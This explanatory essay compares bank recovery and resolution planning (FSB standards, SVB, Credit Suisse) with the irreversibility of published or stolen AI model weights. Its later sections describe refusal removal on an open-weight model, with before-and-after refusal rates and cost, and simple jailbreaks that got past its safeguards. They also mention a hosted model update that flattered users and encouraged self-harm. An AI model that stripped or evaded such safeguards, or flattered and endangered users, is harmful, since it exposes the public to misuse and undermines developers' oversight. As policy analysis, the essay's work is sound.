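# Why Released Model Weights and Catastrophic Harms Limit Recovery Planning at AI Developers

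## What does a bank recovery plan do, and what does it assume?

A recovery plan is a bank's own plan for restoring its finances and staying in business under severe stress. Supervisors began asking large banks for these plans after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when the failure of a few firms did great damage to people who had never dealt with them. Companies that develop advanced AI could also seriously harm outsiders, which raises the question of whether they should write recovery plans too. A bank that has lost capital can raise more, but an AI developer cannot recall the file containing its model once it has published the file or a thief has copied it. Later payments also could not repair some of the harm that people might do with the file, such as starting an epidemic.

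That file holds the model's weights. These are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model does its task well. The weights and a fairly short program to run them make up the model. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model and also change it.

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. A hosted model runs only on servers that its developer controls or contracts, and people use it through an app or a programming interface without ever holding the weights. The developer can watch for misuse, close an account, add a filter or switch the model off, but it can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machine.

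Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own records to write better discharge notes, usually for a small fraction of the original training cost. Fine-tuning can also weaken behaviour the developer deliberately built in, such as refusing to help with a weapon. Whoever holds the weights therefore decides whether the model runs and, to a large degree, what it does.

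### What a plan contains

The international model for bank recovery plans comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which national financial authorities coordinate their policies. The FSB's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2014) sets out twelve features that a country's arrangements for failing financial firms should have. G20 leaders endorsed the twelve in 2011, and the 2014 edition added guidance without changing them. Under the eleventh, any bank whose failure could threaten financial stability should keep a recovery plan with credible options both for stress that hits the bank alone and for stress that hits the whole market. The FSB's decisions are not legally binding, so countries have to write the standard into their own rules. The EU (2014) did so in a directive whose annex lists twenty things a plan must include, such as an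 estimate of how long each step would take.

The first component is a set of indicators that warn of trouble. According to the FSB's *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013), a guidance note on triggers and stress scenarios, large banks rely mostly on numbers: capital ratios, credit-rating downgrades, withdrawals of deposits, and the share of short-term lenders who renew their loans. Some also watch for events that are harder to quantify, such as the sudden loss of senior managers or an adverse court ruling. The Toronto Centre's *Recovery Planning* (2020), a note for supervisors, describes a traffic-light version, in which green means an indicator is normal, amber means it is getting worse, and red means the bank needs to activate recovery options.

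After a breach, staff must inform the supervisor and take the matter to senior management or the board, who then decide which measures, if any, to take. The FSB wants a presumption that the bank will act, but it rejects automatic responses, partly because an emergency measure may provoke a market reaction that makes the stress worse.

A recovery plan gives management a list of options. The FSB's *Essential Elements of Recovery and Resolution Plans*, an annex to the Key Attributes, suggests raising new capital, suspending dividends and bonuses, selling subsidiaries or business units, and asking lenders to voluntarily swap their debt for shares. The bank should also arrange backup funding in case its usual sources become unavailable. For each option, it must work out the steps, time and risks involved, and it must not assume that taxpayers will help.

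During recovery, the bank has to keep its critical functions going. The Toronto Centre defines a critical function as an activity whose interruption, after the bank's failure, would cause significant damage to financial stability or the wider economy. Typical examples are payments, ordinary deposits and lending to small businesses. The need to maintain these functions limits what the bank can do to save itself. For example, selling the subsidiary that processes its customers' payments might bring in a good price but still be the wrong choice if customers couldn't pay their rent while the buyer took over.

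### Recovery and resolution

A bank's senior management writes the recovery plan and carries it out, while supervisors review it and can require the bank to act on it. In the FSB annex, recovery covers the period before the bank meets the legal conditions for a takeover, when it still has a reasonable prospect of saving itself.

Resolution is the process by which a public authority takes over a failing bank and keeps its vital services running. Under the FSB standard, it should begin when the bank is no longer viable, or is likely to become unviable, and has no reasonable prospect of recovering. It should also begin before losses have wiped out all of the shareholders' equity. The authority can then dismiss the managers or sell the bank without its shareholders' consent. It can move the vital services into a bridge institution, a temporary company that runs them until the authority finds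 a buyer or winds the company down. It can also write down the bank's debts or convert them into shares, which is called a bail-in.

The bank usually prepares the recovery plan and the authorities prepare the resolution plan, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) summary *FSB Key Attributes* (2019). In the United States, however, banks submit their own resolution plans, known as "living wills". Two federal agencies reviewed the 2025 plans of the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones and identified no shortcomings, the ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026) reported. The two phases differ in whether the bank can still rescue itself, and who wrote a plan is a poor guide to which phase it covers.

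A bail-in works only if the bank has issued enough of the right debt beforehand. A bank's loss-absorbing capacity is the equity and debt arranged in advance to take losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The FSB's *Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity (TLAC) Principles and Term Sheet* (2015) set a minimum for the banks that matter most to the global system. According to Risk.net's glossary entry *Total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC)*, that minimum has been 18% of risk-weighted assets since January 2022, or 6.75% of leverage exposure, a measure of size that ignores how risky the assets are. The FSB's introduction to the standard (2015) explains that, in principle, the debt must be long-term and not repayable at short notice. Otherwise, holders could demand their money back at the first sign of trouble, leaving no debt to convert.

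### A worked example

Suppose a bank has 14bn of core capital, which is the shareholders' stake and can shrink without the bank defaulting on anybody. It also has 100bn of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans and securities count for more. Its capital ratio is 14/100, or 14%, and its supervisor requires at least 10.5%.

The bank loses 4bn on a batch of bad loans. Ignoring any change in the assets themselves, the ratio falls to 10%, half a point too low. The bank now uses three options from its plan. It sells 1.5bn of new shares. It keeps 0.7bn that it had set aside for dividends and so had not counted as capital. It sells a business unit for 0.3bn above its book value, which also removes 8bn of risk-weighted assets.

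| Step | Core capital (bn) | Risk-weighted assets (bn) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 14.0 | 100 | 14.0% |
| After a 4bn loss | 10.0 | 100 | 10.0% |
| New shares, 1.5bn | 11.5 | 100 | 11.5% |
| Dividends kept, 0.7bn | 12.2 | 100 | 12.2% |
| Unit sold, 0.3bn gain | 12.5 | 92 | 13.6% |

The sale raises the ratio mostly by shrinking the denominator. If the unit had sold for exactly its book value, the ratio would still have reached 12.2/92, or 13.3%.

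This outcome depends on the state of the market. The FSB guidance warns that a bank will get less for what it sells if other banks are trying to make similar sales at the same time. If the unit sells for 1bn below book value and nobody buys the new shares, capital is 10 + 0.7 − 1 = 9.7bn against 92bn of assets. That is 10.54%, just enough to meet the bank's requirement.

If the bank loses 12bn, its capital falls to 2bn, a ratio of 2%, and it needs 8.5bn of new money to reach the minimum. Investors are unlikely to put that much into a bank in this condition, so the resolution authority steps in while some equity remains and converts 10bn of long-term debt into shares. This reduces the bank's debt by 10bn and raises its equity by the same amount, to 12bn, a ratio of 12%. The old shareholders have taken the loss first, the former bondholders own most of the bank, and depositors can keep using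 their accounts.

Before the loss, this bank had 24bn of loss-absorbing capacity, made up of 14bn in equity and 10bn in debt. Converting all the debt restores its equity to at least the required 10.5bn if the loss is no more than 13.5bn. If the bank had held only the 18% minimum, with 14bn in equity and 4bn in debt, conversion after the 12bn loss would have left it with 6bn of equity and a ratio of 6%.

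Conversion also brings in no cash. It cancels debt, which helps a bank whose assets are worth too little but helps much less when depositors are withdrawing their money. The FSB's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026) found the basic legal frameworks mostly in place and listed funding during resolution and cross-border bail-ins among the remaining difficulties.

### The five assumptions

The FSB does not list the assumptions behind these measures, but one can infer five from the example: money can cover the loss, the damage can be repaired, the firm keeps control of what it must act on, there is time between warning and failure, and someone can take over.

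The 4bn and 12bn losses and the capital that covers them are all sums of money, so a supervisor can work out beforehand that this bank would survive a loss of 13.5bn but fail to recover from one of 15bn. Under the FSB standard, countries should have deposit insurance or resolution funds, paid for by the industry, for larger losses. If a government puts in its own money, it should recover any losses from creditors or, if necessary, from the wider financial system. The standard therefore assumes that somebody could in principle pay for the losses at each stage, even though the payer changes.

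A firm can sometimes afford to pay for a harm that it cannot undo, so whether the damage can be repaired is a separate question. In the example, the damage is largely repairable. The equity that the authority creates by conversion serves the same function as the equity that the bank lost, because capital is interchangeable, and a depositor who gets the full balance back has lost at most a few days' use of it. Money can also remedy mistakes in the rescue. Under the FSB standard, a creditor who comes out worse than in an ordinary liquidation has a right to compensation, and the law should provide for payment rather than reverse actions that the authority took in good faith.

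This is an approximation even for banks. If someone loses a job and then a home in the recession after a banking crisis, the banks' recovery does not undo that harm. Recovery plans focus on the condition of the firm. They assume that harm to everyone else follows from the firm's failure and that a rescue will mostly prevent it. The FSB guidance also asks banks to plan for recovery from situations that are only "near-default", on the ground that recovery measures would no longer be effective once the business has failed. The hardest cases are therefore handled through resolution rather than recovery planning.

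Control is easy to overlook because banks have so much of it. The bank in the example could sell a unit because it owned the unit, and could withhold dividends because its board decides on them. The law can also suspend other people's rights when those rights could wreck a rescue. For instance, many financial contracts let a bank's trading partners end the contract when the bank enters resolution. The FSB standard would let the authority suspend that right briefly, such as for two business days, while it moves the contracts to a sound firm. Control is weakest at national borders, where an authority needs foreign courts and regulators to respect its decisions. Three of the twelve Key Attributes deal with cross-border cooperation.

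All three measures in the 4bn case also take time. Selling shares or a business unit usually takes weeks or months, and a seller in a hurry gets a worse price. The FSB therefore wants banks to show that their triggers would go off early enough to be useful, and it warns against triggers tied to figures that lag behind events. In a European Banking Authority review of 23 recovery plans, summarised by the Toronto Centre, every bank had estimated how long its options would take, but many gave too little detail to judge whether the estimates were realistic. Depositors can now withdraw their money within hours, as the bank failures of 2023 showed.

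The last assumption is that someone else can take over. The unit needs a buyer, and in the 12bn case an authority has to be able to run the bank or hand it to someone who can. This works because banks' services are fairly interchangeable. A second bank can hold the same deposits and make the same payments, and most customers would notice little beyond a new name on their statements. The FSB standard has detailed requirements for the handover, including that a bank's key service contracts stay in force when it fails and can be transferred to a new owner.

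### Do the written plans help?

Bank supervisors disagree about the value of recovery planning. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, withdrew its recovery-planning guidelines in March 2026. The OCC (2026) argued that much of the paperwork was "scenario-dependent or otherwise conjectural" and so would probably be of little use in a real crisis. It put the burden at 32,017 hours for each of 21 banks, or about sixteen people working full time for a year. The Federal Reserve has its own guidance for eight large bank holding companies, *Consolidated Recovery Planning for Certain Large Domestic Bank Holding Companies* (2014). Its October 2025 revision only removed references to reputational risk.

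Several commenters in the OCC's consultation wanted to keep the guidelines. One argued that a bank without a plan might panic and make decisions that quickly destroy value. The OCC replied that managers are best placed to respond to events. It relied on its own supervisory experience and gave little data, and its critics gave little more, so the dispute over whether banks need written plans remains open. Managers who improvise need time and something to sell at least as much as managers who follow a plan, so the OCC's position depends on the five assumptions as much as the FSB's does.

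### Preventive gates

A preventive gate is a check that must be passed before someone takes an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights. For example, a developer might test whether the model gives real help to a person trying to make a biological weapon, and publish the weights only if it does not.

Banks have gates too, in a looser sense. A company needs a licence before it can take deposits, and it has to meet capital requirements for as long as it operates. The BIS describes the reforms after the 2007–2008 crisis as an attempt to reduce both the probability and the impact of a large firm's failure. To reduce the probability, regulators require the largest banks to hold extra capital, between 1.0% and 3.5% of risk-weighted assets, and supervise them more closely. A capital requirement serves both purposes. The 10.5% requirement in the example limits how much risk the bank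 can take on with the capital it has, and it also means the bank has capital to absorb losses when loans go bad.

Banking and AI therefore differ in emphasis. Bank supervisors do not expect their gates to stop every failure, and one stated aim of the FSB standard is to let banks that are no longer viable leave the market in an orderly way. If an authority licenses a badly run bank, it can later withdraw the licence, sell the sound parts and see that insured depositors get their money. A developer whose test misses a dangerous capability finds out after the weights are on other people's computers. It can correct the test before the next release, but it cannot recall those copies.

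## Did bank failures bear these assumptions out?

In March 2023 a run brought down Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies, in two days. Nine days later, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over its rival Credit Suisse, one of about thirty banks that regulators treat as important to the global financial system. The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) calls these events the first real large-scale test of its resolution standard. They also test the five assumptions. In both cases, the authorities found money and a buyer, but they had days to do it rather than the weeks or months a sale normally takes.

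### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as start-ups deposited the money they had raised from investors. According to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, about 94% of those deposits were uninsured. SVB put much of the money into long-term, government-backed bonds. These were unlikely to default, but they lost market value when interest rates rose in 2022 and newer bonds paid more.

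Accounting rules let a bank record bonds at cost if it intends to hold them until they mature, so most of this loss did not reduce SVB's reported capital. Its core capital ratio at the end of 2022 was 12%, against an average of 10% at comparable banks, so an indicator based on that ratio would not have triggered a warning.

On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21bn of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8bn and planned to sell $2.25bn of new shares. Selling assets and raising capital are standard recovery options, but depositors took the announcement as a sign of distress. They withdrew more than $40bn the next day, or $42bn according to *Lender of Last Resort* (2025), a legal analysis of central bank lending. SVB told its supervisors to expect another $100bn or more of withdrawals on 10 March. California's bank regulator closed the bank that morning.

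The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) compares this run with the worst earlier ones since the Great Depression:

| Bank | Run began | Share withdrawn | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 30% | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 10% | 16 days |
| Silicon Valley Bank | March 2023 | 25%, with 62% more due the next day | 1 day |
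| Signature Bank | March 2023 | 20%, with 9% more due the next business day | Hours |
| First Republic | March 2023 | 57% | About 7–14 days |

The St. Louis Fed doubts that smartphones account for most of the difference. Large companies could already move deposits electronically in 1984, and they made most of the withdrawals in the earlier runs too. SVB's depositors were unusual because they knew each other. Many had the same venture capital investors, who advised them to withdraw their money, and they talked to each other as they withdrew it.

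Once the run had begun, SVB could not have raised $100bn overnight by selling shares or a subsidiary. It could only have borrowed against its bonds, which takes preparation. In its *Key Takeaways*, the Federal Reserve found that SVB had failed its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals under stress and had no workable plans for getting cash in a crisis. The bank responded partly by changing the assumptions behind its risk measures so that the risks looked smaller.

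Sources disagree over whether a faster loan would have saved SVB. *Lender of Last Resort* describes the bank as solvent, with plenty of collateral, and argues that operational limits and regulators' decisions kept it from getting a large enough loan. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had too little cash or collateral to meet the withdrawals. Both accounts could be right if SVB owned enough bonds but had not arranged to pledge them quickly. Jeffery Zhang, a law professor at the University of Michigan, considers the bank "essentially insolvent" after counting the losses on its bonds. If he is right about the losses, a quick loan would have let more depositors withdraw their money but would not have made the bank solvent. Zhang (2026), in *Too Scared to Use*, also cites SVB as a case in which regulators had a plan and did not follow it.

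The assumption that there is time to act therefore failed in March 2023, but it had held for much of the previous year. SVB's deposits were shrinking in 2022, and its published accounts showed its unrealised losses. Supervisors formally criticised its handling of interest-rate risk in November 2022 and planned to lower its rating, but the bank failed before they finished. A plan that made SVB act on these earlier warning signs might have helped, but by 9 March even a good plan would have left it few options.

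The government then gave other banks the time that SVB had lacked. On Sunday 12 March, the authorities promised to protect every deposit at SVB and at Signature Bank, which New York's regulator had closed that day. The Federal Reserve also began offering banks one-year loans against their bonds. Banks' borrowing from its existing emergency facility rose from $4.6bn on 9 March to $152.9bn on 15 March, according to the Richmond Fed.

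The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits and handles failed banks, moved SVB's deposits into a bridge bank and by 26 March had agreed a sale to First-Citizens Bank. In *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, a speech he gave as the FDIC's acting chairman, Hill (2025) compared the bridge bank to a melting ice cube, because depositors kept leaving and the business lost value while the agency looked for a buyer. He now wants the FDIC to aim for a sale over the first weekend.

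Reg Report's *Fed set to release Silicon Valley Bank review findings Friday* (2023) gave the FDIC's early estimate of the losses from SVB and Signature as $22.5bn. Of this, $19.2bn came from protecting uninsured depositors, and the law requires other banks to repay that part through a special levy. Shareholders were not rescued. The public sector still had to advance a great deal of money. Hill put the Federal Reserve loans that the FDIC took on from the three failed American banks at $273bn, and the FDIC took nearly nine months to repay them.

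### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse had much more warning and a much better plan. According to the FSB, clients and other banks withdrew as much as 12–15bn Swiss francs a day in early October 2022, amid rumours about its solvency. The bank held 230bn francs of assets it could sell easily and got through the month without central bank help.

A run on a second bank, Credit Suisse, began on 15 March 2023, days after SVB failed. That evening, the Swiss authorities announced that Credit Suisse still met its capital and liquidity requirements. By 19 March, the Swiss regulator, FINMA, had judged that the bank was no longer viable because it was running out of cash. Its capital ratios were still above the required minimum.

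FINMA had a resolution ready for Credit Suisse. Zhang notes that a year earlier it had described the bank's emergency plans as "effective and ready to implement". It had also spent months preparing with American and British authorities. Its valuations suggested that a full bail-in would have left the bank with core capital of about 44% of risk-weighted assets, roughly four times the requirement in the worked example.

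The authorities chose the sale to UBS instead. They wrote off about $17bn of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, debt that counts towards a bank's capital because its terms allow it to absorb losses when the bank is in serious trouble. The prepared resolution would also have cancelled the shares and converted all of the bank's bail-in bonds into new ones, according to the summary of the FSB review in PwC's *FSB-Bericht zum Ausfall von Banken im Jahr 2023*. The sale spared those bondholders and left shareholders with a reduced stake, so Credit Suisse's loss-absorbing capacity covered only part of the loss it was meant to cover, and public support made up the difference. According to Zhang, the Swiss National Bank provided $108bn of liquidity, and the government offered UBS about $10bn of cover against losses on Credit Suisse's assets.

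The FSB found that the Swiss authorities doubted whether their prepared resolution would end the crisis of confidence. A merger offered immediate certainty. They worried that bondholders' losses in a bail-in would spread to other markets, that clients might not trust a recapitalised Credit Suisse standing on its own, and that something might go wrong in carrying out the bail-in. Staff at the US securities regulator had also warned of legal challenges to converting bonds held by American investors. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, accepted that winding up the bank was legally possible. "In practice, however, the economic damage would be considerable," she said, as quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan report notes* (2023).

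Their caution is understandable. Clients can take a high capital ratio as evidence that a bank can absorb losses, but Credit Suisse's clients also doubted whether its business had a future, and converting debt into shares would not have settled that doubt.

The sale of Credit Suisse to UBS bore out the assumption that someone can take over, but Switzerland can't easily repeat it, because no domestic rival is large enough to buy UBS if it fails. UBS was the only other Swiss bank of comparable size, and Zhang puts the merged bank's balance sheet at about twice the country's annual output.

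### Why did the plans go unused?

The FSB and Zhang draw nearly opposite lessons from these events. The FSB concluded that its framework was sound, because years of preparation had given the Swiss a workable alternative to the merger. It found that authorities in the American failures had little planning information and very little time. It argued that long-term debt able to absorb losses would have helped. Signature had not yet filed a resolution plan; its first was due that June, according to American Banker's *Gruenberg long term debt uninsured deposit reform coming for big banks*. The FSB therefore suggested looking at whether more banks should have to plan.

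Zhang gives two reasons why more plans of the same kind might not help. First, a resolution plan deals with one firm, but a panic spreads across many, and officials often can't tell at the start whether they are facing a single failure or a panic. SVB had an unusual business, but rising interest rates had hurt the bond holdings of every bank. Second, officials are reluctant to try an untested procedure when a mistake could set off a recession, and in SVB's case wealthy depositors were also publicly demanding a rescue. Officials turn to guarantees and mergers because those have worked before.

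Zhang's remedy is to give regulators more practice. The FDIC has handled thousands of small failures, often closing a bank on Friday and reopening it on Monday. Zhang proposes that Congress extend the special regime for the largest financial companies to much smaller ones, perhaps those with $25bn of assets, so that regulators could learn to use it when less was at stake. He points to the Federal Reserve, which took nine months to set up six emergency lending programmes in the 2008 crisis but launched thirteen in two months during the pandemic.

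Zhang's account explains Credit Suisse better than the FSB's does. Even a well-prepared alternative provides limited protection if regulators are unwilling to choose it in a crisis. The FSB was also reviewing its own standard. But Zhang overstates his case on SVB. The resolution plan that the bank filed in 2022 listed a sale of the whole bank among its options, and the FDIC eventually sold most of it to a single buyer. The government improvised the guarantee for uninsured depositors and the support for other banks, but no plan written by SVB could have provided these.

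Regulators have since focused more on what a bank can do at short notice. Hill said the FDIC had stopped asking large banks for "speculative" analysis of how they might fail, but still expected them to be able to set up an online data room quickly so bidders could inspect the business. The FSB's latest resolution report describes a similar move towards testing in several countries. In June 2025, the Swiss government proposed making banks prepare collateral in advance for central bank loans, which would address a weakness that SVB's failure exposed.

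### The American repeal of 2026

The OCC went further by repealing its recovery-planning guidelines, which covered banks with at least $100bn of assets. When the OCC (2026) announced the repeal on 31 March, Comptroller Jonathan Gould argued that such planning distracted banks from running a sound business.

Of the eight comments the OCC received, one said that the exercise taught each part of a bank its role in a crisis, and two objected to the lack of data. Several cited the failures of 2023 as a reason to keep or strengthen the guidelines. The OCC replied that, in its experience, the plans had not been useful.

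The 2023 bank failures provide little evidence for either side, because the OCC's guidelines did not apply to any of the three American banks that failed. The guidelines covered only banks with a federal charter. SVB had a California charter, and state regulators also closed the other two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures* (2023). All three were also below the OCC's asset threshold, which was $250bn from 2018 until October 2024. The largest, First Republic, had $213bn.

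Because these banks did not have to write OCC-style plans, their failures can't show that such plans are useless or that they would have saved the banks. A better test would compare covered banks with similar uncovered ones under the same stress, but the rule contains no such comparison. In October 2024 the OCC extended the guidelines to banks with $100bn or more in assets, reasoning that planning was most beneficial for banks of that size. Thirteen months later it proposed to scrap the guidelines, citing a new supervisory approach.

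Cost does not settle whether the plans are worth requiring either. The OCC expects the repeal to save about $20m a year. The plans would justify that cost if they prevented one loss of $22.5bn, the early estimate for SVB and Signature, about every 1,100 years. The true cost may be several times higher, because $20m is only about $30 for each of the 672,000 hours of work that the OCC estimated for all 21 banks. Even then, the plans would need only a small effect to be worth having. The OCC's case therefore depends on its claim that they have almost no effect, or do harm by distracting managers from financial risks.

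The agency still expects every bank to have the kind of plan SVB most needed, a contingency funding plan that sets out where the bank would find cash under stress.

### What the rescues did not restore

The 2023 rescues restored access to deposits and kept most banking services running. But when a banking crisis spreads through an economy, much of the lost output never comes back, even after the banks recover.

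*Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) studied output after financial and political crises in a large set of rich and poor countries. It found that the losses were highly persistent. Growth usually resumed, but output did not return to its earlier path.

Small permanent losses in output add up. If a crisis lowers output by 3% in every later year, and future losses are discounted at 5% a year, the total is 0.03/0.05, or 60% of one year's output. In 2010 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international bank capital standards, reviewed published estimates of the output lost to banking crises and found a median cumulative loss of 63% of a year's pre-crisis output. The median was about 19% in studies that assumed the economy eventually caught up, and about 158% in those that allowed for a permanent loss.

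The figures vary widely because the losses are hard to estimate. Banking crises often follow booms, so extending the trend from the boom years may overstate how much the economy would have grown without a crisis. Recessions are also both a cause and a result of bank failures. Still, even the lowest of these figures is a large loss.

Banks can usually repair their balance sheets or pass their business to someone else, often with public money, but the people harmed by a crisis get back only part of what they lost. Because some bank failures also cause irreversible harm, the contrast with AI is partly one of degree. SVB had run out of time for an orderly recovery before the authorities stepped in, but they could still close the bank on a Friday morning and remove the main reason for other depositors to run by guaranteeing its deposits that weekend.

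## Why can weights not be taken back once they are published or stolen?

Model weights are an ordinary computer file, and every download makes a complete copy that works as well as the original. Nothing the developer does to its own copy affects anyone else's. When California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank, it closed the only place where depositors could withdraw their money, but a developer that withdraws a published model has no comparable place to close.

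Publishing a model breaks the assumption about control more directly than it breaks the other four assumptions behind bank recovery. The developer still controls its own servers and staff, but the model now also runs on other people's machines.

### What happens to the file

A developer usually publishes weights by uploading them to a website such as Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. Other people download the weights, pass them on and put copies on other sites. If the developer later deletes the original page, people can no longer download the weights there, but the other copies remain.

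*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, which it could not have done with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face.

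At that rate, a model would already have about 700,000 downloads if its developer took a week to find a serious fault. Fewer people than that would have downloaded it, because automated systems often fetch the same file many times, but the count also leaves out copies that people share privately.

The copies soon stop being identical. Someone who wants to run a large model on a smaller machine can store each of its numbers less precisely, which shrinks the file and usually makes the model slightly less accurate. Other people fine-tune the model or merge it with a related one by combining the two sets of numbers. Each change produces a new file, so a website that searches for exact copies of the original will miss it. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, in several countries, which makes it harder to work out who is accountable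 for harm.

All of these copies can run without contacting the developer. A developer cannot rely on a built-in expiry date or remote off switch, because the weights are only numbers and any such check would have to be in the program that runs them. Whoever holds the file can edit that program or use a different one. A developer could instead distribute encrypted weights that run only on approved hardware, but people could then no longer change the model freely, so this would not be an open-weight release in the usual sense.

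Corrections to a released model tend to reach the people who were least likely to do harm with it. Suppose a developer finds that its model gives dangerous advice, fixes the fault and publishes a new version. A hospital that uses the model to write discharge notes will probably install the new version, but someone who downloaded the model for the dangerous advice will keep the old one.

Unlike with a hosted model, the developer also can't see what people do with the copies. It usually learns of misuse only if a victim, investigator or researcher discovers it, so it has very few of the early-warning indicators that a bank's recovery plan relies on.

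The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reaches the same conclusions about open weights: developers cannot recall them, their safeguards are easier to remove, and people can use them without being monitored. Bengio also co-wrote the paper by Casper and colleagues, so the two sources are not independent. But the argument depends mostly on how computer files work, and people who favour open release generally accept it, though they disagree about how much it matters.

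### What refusal removal achieves

Developers protect models by running separate programs that screen requests and answers, and by training the model itself to decline harmful requests. Only the effects of that training are stored in the weights.

In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, its protections included systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The first two protect people who use the model through Z.ai's service. A developer can publish such tools alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues describe them as trivial to disable for anyone who has the weights.

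A model's trained refusals are copied along with its weights, but anyone who holds the weights can alter them so that the model stops declining harmful requests. This is called refusal removal, and one common form is abliteration. Refusal removal gives the user access to what the model could already do, including things the developer had trained it to withhold, but does not teach the model anything new.

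Anthropic, an American developer, measured the effect on GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the model refused more than 90% of harmful requests on standard tests before the change. According to ITmedia's Japanese trade report *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, it afterwards refused about 3% on one test, 2% on another and 12% on a third. The altered model did as well as the original on tests of scientific ability and lost only a few per cent on some tests of hacking ability. Computing for the change cost about $4,400.

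Only the first person to make the change has to pay the $4,400. Several developers released altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch, so a later user could download one. Z.ai presumably spent far more than $4,400 on the safeguards, and it cannot recover the difference by spending more on this version of the model.

Many attackers may not need an altered copy. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of these tests, reports that two simple techniques that left the weights unchanged got past the model's safeguards 64% and 92% of the time, compared with 100% for the altered copy.

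Stronger refusals would make these simpler techniques less effective, but they would not stop people from altering the weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI, measured how well GLM-5.2, the previous version, resisted manipulative prompts. It added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are. Casper and colleagues likewise think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They think protective techniques can, at most, make harmful changes take much more work.

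Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. This number is a poor measure of harm, because many of these models have few users and some have legitimate users. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, people make altered models mainly for simulated attacks, in which security teams test their own defences.

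The harm is clearest with image generators. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The developers of the original models can't withdraw the altered versions.

### Release, leak and theft

Weights can leave a developer's control in three ways: the developer publishes them, someone with permission to hold them passes them on, or an intruder steals them. The file works the same afterwards, but the developer's position differs in each case.

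A developer that publishes weights chooses when to do it, so it can first test the model and warn people who might need to prepare. It also gives everyone permission to use the weights. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it, so most of the copying that followed was legal.

The best-known leak involved LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. In February 2023 Meta announced the models and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, in early March, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and people began sharing them through BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file directly from each other. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people could still share the files through BitTorrent because it doesn't store them on a central server.

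Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run a compressed version of the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 fine-tuning the same model to follow instructions. They put a demonstration online but soon took it down, partly over safety concerns. By then other people could repeat the work. That July, Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

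LLaMA was much weaker than today's models, and no one has documented any catastrophic harm from the leak. But the leak shows that weights shared with a limited group can become public if one member breaks the rules. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of one of Mistral's models.

Thefts are harder to count. In October 2022, the company behind NovelAI, a service for generating stories and pictures, confirmed that intruders had broken into its code repositories. Its image models soon circulated online. The models were commercially valuable but far from the most capable AI systems of the time.

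As far as the public record shows, no leading developer has confirmed a theft of weights from its frontier models, the most capable models of their day. The known security failures involved other information. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details about the design of its technology, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres.

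This record is weak evidence that no theft has happened. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner might not notice. A company that did notice might have commercial or security reasons to stay quiet, and a government that had stolen a model for its own use would have no reason to disclose the theft. Leaks are easier to confirm because the leaked files appear in public.

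A stolen model might spread less than a published one, because a government that steals weights to gain an advantage would probably want to keep them from everyone else. The developer would still have no way to delete the copies, and it might not know who had them or even that they had been stolen. Theft also bypasses every check that a developer makes before a release. A company that has decided never to publish its weights still has to protect them from intruders, and if that protection fails, it is in much the same position as a company that published.

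Stealing the weights differs from distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Distillation can reproduce some of a hosted model's abilities, but the developer can at least cut off the accounts involved before they collect more answers.

### Fable 5 and GLM-5.3

Two cases from the summer of 2026 show why it matters who holds a model's weights. In June, Anthropic was hosting two powerful new models. It offered Fable 5 to the public but limited Mythos 5 to selected organisations because it considered that model's hacking abilities too dangerous for broad release.

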